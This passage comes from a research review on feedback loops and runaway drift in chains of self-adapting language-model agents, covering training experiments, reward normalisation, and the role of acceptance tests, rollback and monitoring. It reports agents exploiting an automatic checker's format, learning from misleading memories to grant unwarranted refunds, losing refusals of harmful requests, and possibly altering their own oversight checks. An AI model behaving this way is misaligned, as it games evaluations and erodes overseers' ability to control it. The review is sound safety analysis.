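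Chen's group contrasts the 250 steps with R-Zero's reported improvement over 45 steps for the Solver and 15 for the Challenger. The two projects used different models, rewards and tasks, and the step counts do not show how long R-Zero could have kept improving. Neither project measured its loop gain.

It is also unclear how far the agents in Multi-Agent Evolve are separate learners. One model with three billion parameters plays all three roles, so training one role can change the others. The researchers turned off training for one role at a time. Without training on the Solver's work, the average score still rose to 57.79%, a rise more than half as large as with all three roles trained. This shows that useful learning can pass between roles that share weights. But a role's behaviour can still change when its own training is off, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if one agent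 stayed fixed.

The filter also depends on the Judge, whose behaviour changes as the shared model is trained. The filter evidently worked well enough in this run, but over a longer one the Judge might begin accepting questions it would once have rejected. The researchers could detect this by periodically testing the Judge on a fixed set of human-graded questions.

### Instability from reward normalisation

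*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an ordinary training problem could be mistaken for co-adaptation. The researchers trained three agents to answer questions by searching for information. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence. If it does, the verifier calls a search agent. Otherwise, it calls an answer agent to write the reply. All three learn from whether the final answer is correct.

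In one version, each agent was a separate model with seven billion parameters. The verifier learned not to call the search agent. Together, the agents answered 28.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 42.1% for a single agent trained by the same method. The cause may be a loop in which the verifier learns to search less because the results are poor, so the search agent gets less practice and doesn't improve.

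The researchers trace the problem to how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. GRPO samples several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. The basic version uses the same average and standard deviation for every agent.

This causes trouble if some agents act mostly in attempts that fail. Let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation over all attempts, and let μ_k and σ_k be the same quantities over the steps at which agent k acts. Feng's group shows that the shared scaling multiplies the average squared size of the agent's gradient, the change that training calculates for its weights, by about

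(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

The full equation has an extra term, which they say is usually small.

Suppose four of five attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the search agent acts three times in the failed attempt and once in a successful one. The overall average is 0.8 and σ² is 0.16, while the search agent's own average is 0.25 and σ_k² is 0.1875. The formula gives 0.49 / 0.16, or about 3.1. The factor would always be 1 if the method used the agent's own average and standard deviation, so the squared size of the agent's updates is roughly three times what it would be in that case. This can happen without any agent responding to another's learning, although learning could make the rewards more or less uneven.

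Dr. MAS therefore scales each agent's rewards separately, using that agent's own average and standard deviation. With three separate seven-billion-parameter models, this raised the average score from 28.0% to 43.8%. Using only the separate averages gave 39.1%, and using only the separate standard deviations gave 42.9%.

These results make reward normalisation the best explanation for how the failure began. However, large updates evidently do not always lead to failure. The published plots of sudden, very large updates come from runs with smaller, three-billion-parameter models, and those runs did not collapse. They averaged 34.5% with shared scaling and 36.9% with separate scaling.

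The remedy's success does not rule out a contribution from co-adaptation either. Better scaling changes how far each agent moves in response to the others, which can also stabilize a loop that overshoots. And once bad updates had made the verifier less likely to search, the agents could have sustained the problem by themselves. The researchers could test this by switching the failed team to separate scaling and continuing to train it. If the verifier started searching again, the bad scaling would have been sustaining the failure, but if it did not, the loop might be. Feng's group used separate scaling from the start, so their comparison shows how to prevent the failure but not whether the agents could recover from it.

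They also say that other sources of instability remain, including the difficulty of deciding which agent deserves credit for a result. Multi-Agent Evolve already scales rewards separately for its three roles, which may partly explain why its training stayed stable. Researchers who train several agents and report a collapse should at least check whether rewards were scaled separately for each agent before attributing the collapse to the co-adaptation loop.

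### The systems compared

The causes in this table are judgements based on the available controls. None of the experiments removed the original cause of a harmful change and then measured whether the loop kept the change growing.

| System | Who learns or changes | Return path | Outcome | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoMoHa's alternating baseline | Engineer and Solver, in long phases | Task results train the Engineer, whose harness shapes the Solver's next attempts | Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5% | Failed Solver training, possibly made worse by an unsuitable harness |
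| JoMoHa's coordinated method | Engineer and Solver, mostly together | The same | 97.0% success, with little loss of compatibility | Coordinated learning, though the tests don't isolate which part preserved compatibility |
| WHALE | One model's weights and its harness, with a frozen program writer | The model's results select the harness, which shapes its training attempts | Gains in three domains, but one maths run became unstable | Useful changes in each part helped the other; a lucky but poor harness may have upset the unstable run |
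| R-Zero | Challenger and Solver | The Solver's results guide the Challenger, whose problems train the Solver | Scores rose over three iterations while answer accuracy fell from 79% to 63% | Harder problems gave useful practice but made majority answers less reliable |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | One model in three roles | The Judge's scores and the Solver's failures guide the Proposer, whose questions train the model | Improvement for more than 250 steps | Useful practice questions, with a filter that removed many bad ones |
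| Dr. MAS before its remedy | Verifier, search agent and answer agent | All three learn from the team's final answer | The verifier stopped searching, and the average score was 28.0% | Shared reward normalisation, with a possible contribution from co-adaptation |

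## Could a deployed chain of agents run away?

The mathematics of feedback allows runaway drift, but whether it could happen in a chain that serves customers is a separate question. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. The agents keep adapting after release.
2. They learn from signals that other agents shape.
3. A return path carries changes downstream back to agents upstream.
4. The loop gain exceeds one over a range of behaviour wide enough to matter.
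5. Nobody notices the drift and stops it in time.

A chain can run away only if all of these conditions hold. There is the most direct evidence for continued adaptation and the least for the size of the loop gain.

### Adaptation after release

Some agents keep adapting after release. Cursor's coding model can change every five hours. Lin and colleagues also examine two open-source frameworks for self-evolving agents: OpenClaw, which adds self-modification to a more conventional agent, and Hermes, which is built around self-modification.

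Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this kind of change makes agents less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent went through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and summarised the strategies that had worked. With the summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, compared with 99.4% without them. A control with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the drop came from the content of the summaries or from the longer prompt.

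They also wrote 40 short histories of an agent's past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history included users' feedback, which tended to favour a shortcut such as handing out refunds. When seven language models handled a new request after reading such a history, an average of 71.8% of their answers were unsafe for the user or the business, compared with none without the histories.

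Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the result shows that models follow misleading experience, but not how often agents acquire it. A longer run, in which a service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, comes closer to answering that. The researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds earn good ratings. More refunds could then earn more high ratings and strengthen the lesson. This would be a self-sustaining loop, though in a simulation with only one agent.

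Changes to weights and tools also did harm. Models that trained on tasks they had generated became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. When agents made a tool for one task and then faced a similar but more sensitive task, 65.5% of the tests ended unsafely on average, either because the tool had a security flaw or because the agent used it carelessly.

Most of these experiments studied single agents. The closest to a chain was a test in which a search program rearranged a coding workflow over 20 rounds to raise its scores. The final workflow wrote three answers independently and combined them in a last step. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last step tended to favor detailed answers, including more fully harmful ones. The search program changed only the arrangement of the steps, so no agent was adapting to another.

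*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 40 histories on 11 newer models. It also tried telling the models to be careful with their memories. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Domain | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
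| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The effect was large in every domain, though in sales the models often answered unsafely even without a memory. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any domain, so a misleading memory does not always make an agent answer unsafely. The two studies share several researchers and much of their design, so the second is a useful update but not an independent replication.

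The main objection to this premise is that many deployed agents may hardly adapt at all. A company can pin a version, meaning it keeps using one fixed release until its engineers choose another. Even researchers who build self-improving systems do this. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's harness for up to 15 rounds, but the harness no longer changes once it goes into service. It is unclear how common pinning is, because the available accounts describe individual products. If most companies pin every part of their agents, the argument fails for most chains most of the time.

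However, pinning a model fixes only its weights, and the memory experiments changed what the agents did without changing their weights. A pin also expires when the supplier retires the model, which the contact-centre company faced about once a year. A chain that changes once a year can still contain a loop, but its engineers have a long time to examine each update.

### Signals from other agents

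Agents already learn from one another outside the laboratory. On the discussion site Moltbook, OpenClaw agents post, comment and vote. Liu and colleagues let agents based on four language models use the site for 48 hours and recorded how the agents changed themselves. Some models read the posts but changed almost nothing, while others, especially MiniMax-M2.1, rewrote the file that holds an agent's core instructions. Agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly left those instructions unchanged.

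The researchers expected that learning from strangers might make the agents easier to attack. They took the instruction file that one MiniMax agent had rewritten, gave it to all four models, and tried 30 attacks in which a web page contained hidden instructions. The number of successful attacks instead fell from 16 to 10 for the most vulnerable model and by one to three for each of the others. The agents probably became harder to attack because 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, where they learned from one another, happened to be about safety.

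This experiment is good evidence that agents can learn from other agents' output and that such learning isn't always harmful. It is weak evidence about the average effect, since the attack test used only one rewritten file. Liu and colleagues also suspect that people influenced much of what appeared on the site. They did not measure whether their agents' own posts changed anyone else, so the experiment does not show a loop.

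The designer of a commercial chain can limit how much agents shape each other's learning signals, for example by basing the triage agent's reward on a fixed check of its summaries. But a fixed check covers only what its designers thought of, and companies have good reasons to reward results instead. Intercom trained Fin's retrieval model on documents that had proved useful to later stages because it wanted the model to find such documents. Agents probably do shape each other's learning signals in many chains that learn from their own results, though the influence may be small in some.

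### Return paths between companies

Suppose one supplier provides the triage agent, another provides the research agent, and the software company builds only the reply agent. The triage supplier retrains its model on customers' reactions. The loop now passes through three companies, and each sees only its own inputs and outputs. If summaries get shorter, the research supplier cannot tell whether its own last update helped cause the change.

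Hopkins and colleagues formalize this problem by drawing the supply chain as a graph of models and datasets. They assume that each company can see only those within m steps of its own. A company's model may therefore be part of a loop longer than m steps. The company would then contribute to the drift and be harmed by it, without being able to see the loop that connects the two.

Companies could try to piece together the whole picture by sharing explanations of their models. A simple kind of explanation estimates how much a model's output moves when each input changes slightly. Multiplying these estimates along the chain should show how a change at the start affects the output at the end. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, if the errors in the estimates are independent and some technical conditions hold, the average squared error after d models is at most

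C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

Here e is the squared error in the explanation furthest upstream, and C and K depend on the models and the errors. If C is greater than one, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In experiments with small neural networks, explanations combined in this way pointed further from the true direction as the chain grew longer or each model took inputs from more suppliers. The problem would be worse for a learning chain, because such explanations describe how fixed models respond and leave out how they would retrain.

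Hopkins and colleagues illustrate a loop between companies but do not document an incident. In their example, customers use a language model to write articles, the model's developer collects those articles as training data for the next version, and the texts become more alike. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, by Hammond and co-authors, also lists feedback loops among the dynamics that could destabilise groups of agents. Shao and colleagues class that report as conceptual work.

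Long return paths may be too weak to matter, since inputs from outside a loop may dampen it, as Hopkins and colleagues note. If only 30% of the triage supplier's training data comes from this help desk, and the loop doesn't affect the rest, the return link might be about 30% as strong, and a loop gain of 1.2 would fall to 0.36. But the loop can affect the rest of the data when other help desks use the same model. If the supplier serves 100 help desks, each contributes only 1% of the data, yet an update changes the summaries in all 100 at once. Their agents may all respond in the same way, in which case the supplier would receive the full effect.

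Separate ownership can also prevent loops from forming. *HarnessX* can retrain a model and rewrite its harness from the same records, but acknowledges that this is impractical when different organisations control them and do not coordinate. A company that never shares its customers' reactions with its suppliers removes one return path, but also keeps the suppliers from learning about real faults.

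### Measuring the loop gain

Even with a complete return path, a disturbance dies out if the loop gain is below one. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a reflexivity matrix to give the spectral threshold, and they explain why an ordinary log cannot supply the matrix's entries. Each entry describes how agent i's training would have responded if agent j had behaved differently while everything else stayed the same, but the log records only what the agents actually did.

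For example, suppose that in March the triage agent's summaries got shorter and the research agent began passing on more passages. The first change may have caused the second. Or a confusing new product may have caused both, by making customers write vaguer messages and making the help pages harder to search. The log would look the same in either case, so estimating an entry requires an experiment or some other way to tell whether one change caused the other.

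The company could measure the research agent's response to the triage agent as follows:

1. Run one month of customer messages through two fixed versions of the triage agent, one of which writes summaries that are ten words shorter on average.
2. Make 20 identical copies of the research agent. Train ten on the first set of summaries and ten on the second, until they stop improving.
3. Give all 20 copies the same test summaries and count the passages they pass on.
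4. Divide the difference between the two groups' averages by ten words.

Both groups learn from the same customers in the same month, so a product launch cannot explain the difference between them. Training ten copies in each group shows how much of the difference could be luck. The third step gives every copy the same summaries to measure what the copies have learned, not their immediate reaction to shorter text. That reaction can still reach the reply agent, and it belongs in a separate entry in the matrix.

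Suppose the first group passes on 4.0 passages and the second 4.6. The response is then 0.06 passages for every word removed. If similar experiments showed that each extra passage makes the reply 20 words longer, and that each extra word of reply leads the triage agent to cut another 0.5 words, the gain of this loop would be

0.06 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.6

and the disturbance would die out. But if each of the three measurements could be wrong by 20%, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.04. Small errors in each link can therefore hide whether the loop is stable. The last measurement would also be the hardest, because it depends on how customers react.

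The true entry of the reflexivity matrix could be larger than the value measured in the experiment, because the entry is an upper limit across all changes to the triage agent and the experiment tries only one. But the experiment also shows the direction of the response, which the matrix leaves out, so the experimental result may be a better guide to how the chain will behave. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave it to future work to test whether estimated values predict observed instability.

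None of the experiments on language-model agents described earlier measured a loop gain. There is some reason to expect most released chains to have gains below one, since a chain that quickly went wrong would probably fail its tests before release. But those tests cover the chain only at launch, and the gain can change as the agents learn, when a supplier replaces a model, or when a disturbance is larger than any in the tests. The refund episode in the experiment by Shao and colleagues shows that an agent can appear stable for 50 rounds before one unusual event changes its behaviour.

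### Growth that stops by itself

Drift may eventually stop because of saturation, even if the gain is above one near the starting point. As a behaviour approaches a limit, such as the shortest possible summary, each further change has less effect.

To see what it does, let x be the number of words that the triage agent has cut from its original 120-word summaries. Suppose that one trip round the loop changes x to

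2x / (1 + x/100)

A small cut roughly doubles on each trip. A cut of one word becomes about 24 words after five trips and 91 after ten, then levels off at 100, which leaves the summaries 20 words long. If we replace the 100 in the formula with 5, the cut stops growing at five words, which few customers would notice. Both loops start with a gain of two, so the initial gain does not determine how much harm a loop does.

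Saturation is therefore a good objection to predictions of unlimited drift, but a weaker one to predictions of serious harm. It can also mislead engineers who measure the gain late. Once the summaries are near their final length of 20 words, a small disturbance halves on each trip around the loop, so the engineers would measure a gain of 0.5 and might conclude that the loop had always been safe.

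### Tests before each update

Companies can run an acceptance test on each proposed update and reject it if it does badly. *HarnessX* applies a strict version called the seesaw constraint, which rejects any harness edit that makes the agent fail a task it previously solved. A fixed program applies the rule, so the language model proposing the edits cannot override it. Every accepted edit comes with a description of its intended effects and an earlier version to restore if the edit fails.

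The agent got worse even though this seems to guarantee that it never will. On 103 questions that required several steps of searching, an agent using GPT-5.4 reached 73.8% in the fourth round but had fallen to 49.5% by the end of the 15-round run.

*HarnessX* attributes the fall in score to small losses that the rule could not detect. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in either of two attempts. If an edit lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 70%, the chance of passing the test falls only from 99% to 91%, so the gate will usually miss the loss. After several such edits, many tasks can be unreliable while still counting as solved. Because the measured score fell, some tasks must have failed both attempts. Perhaps they passed by luck when the gate checked the edit, then failed when the next round tested them.

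The decline averaged a little over two points a round, while the researchers put the uncertainty in a single round's score at 8.5 points either way. The decline would therefore have been hard to detect by comparing each version only with the previous one, but a comparison with the version from ten rounds earlier would have shown a large fall.

A customer-service test shows how similar edits can accumulate. In each of five consecutive rounds, the system added another reminder to the agent's instructions. The rate at which the agent followed the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The language model that reviews edits detected that all five were of the same type, but it approved a sixth, and the rate fell to 80.7%. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing the reminders with a different design.

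On the search questions, the researchers prevented the decline by keeping several harnesses and sending each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks. An edit then affected only the tasks assigned to its harness. The system reached its highest score, 87.4%, at the end of the run. This is strong evidence that isolating changes can help, although the researchers measured the result on the same tasks they had used to choose the edits.

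Acceptance tests have another weakness in a chain. The model stayed fixed in these tests while its harness changed, but in a chain the other agents also change, so an update that works now may stop working later. In JoMoHa's collapse, for example, one harness harmed the next Solver far more than the Solver from its own stage.

Two updates that each pass testing can also fail when they are deployed together. Suppose the triage and research agents each have a new version ready. The company tests each new version with the old version of the other agent. Both pass and go into service that night, in a combination nobody has tested. For three agents, each with an old and a new version, there are eight combinations, and testing one update at a time covers only four, including the current chain. With ten agents, it covers 11 out of 1,024.

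The company could instead release one update at a time and test each new agent with several past and proposed versions of its neighbours. It could also let copies of the downstream agents retrain before approving the change. An ordinary acceptance test runs before the other agents have adapted, so it can miss harm that appears only after each agent in the loop has adapted in turn. The additional tests cost more, and they may be impossible if another company owns the neighbouring agent.

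### Rollback and monitoring

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after something goes wrong. In a chain of learning agents, the company should restore versions that previously worked together, and it must restore everything that has changed. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six forms, including notes, log files, program code and instruction files. If the company restored only the instruction files, an agent could still read the same lesson in a note.

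The company also cannot restore its customers' habits. If customers have learned to write differently, the old agents will receive different writing than they did before. If a rollback removes 99% of the drift in a loop with a gain of 1.2, the drift will return to its former size in about 25 trips, or less than a month at one trip a day. Rollback therefore gives engineers time to weaken the loop but does not itself change the gain.

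How much time they have depends on the gap between a change they can detect and one that does serious harm. If D is the smallest change their monitoring can detect, H is the change at which serious harm begins, and g is a constant loop gain above one, the number of trips between the two is

ln(H/D) / ln(g)

Suppose harm begins when the change is ten times the smallest the company can detect. With a gain of 1.2, the company has between 12 and 13 trips to respond, but with a gain of 1.5 it has fewer than six. If each trip takes a week, it has more than a month even at the higher gain. If each takes a day, a team that needs two weeks to find and repair the fault will be too late in both cases. The argument that drift could run away is therefore strongest for chains that update quickly, where automatic limits may have to stop an update before a person has understood it.

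Monitoring also has to measure the right thing, which the help desk's resolution rate did not. *HarnessX* had a similar problem when an accepted edit raised the score on the search questions from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the new successes were genuine, but in some the agent had exploited the format that the automatic checker expected. The scores showed only an improvement. An analysis of detailed records revealed the exploit in the next round, and the system soon added a safeguard.

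Lin and colleagues raise a more basic concern: a self-evolving agent may be able to change the checks meant to restrain it. The obvious safeguard is to keep the acceptance test, the reference version and the power to stop updates outside the agents' control, so that they can still limit drift. A company can do this for agents it runs itself, but for the others it may have to rely on a supplier's assurance that these controls are in place.

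### Cases in deployed systems

None of the studies or company accounts discussed so far documents runaway drift in a deployed chain of learning language-model agents. The closest cases each meet only part of the definition. The two Amazon sellers never changed their pricing rules, Cursor's coding model was the only learner, and the OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins were successive versions from one company.

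People eventually noticed and intervened in all three cases, which counts against the premise that nobody would. But these cases were also the easiest to recognise, since a $23 million book and a sudden interest in goblins are hard to miss. If a help desk's summaries gradually lost useful detail, the only sign might be a rise in complaints. For the case to be documented, the help desk's owner would have to identify the drift, trace it to a loop and have some reason to publish the result. The lack of documented cases suggests that dramatic failures are rare or brief, but it is much weaker evidence about slow ones.
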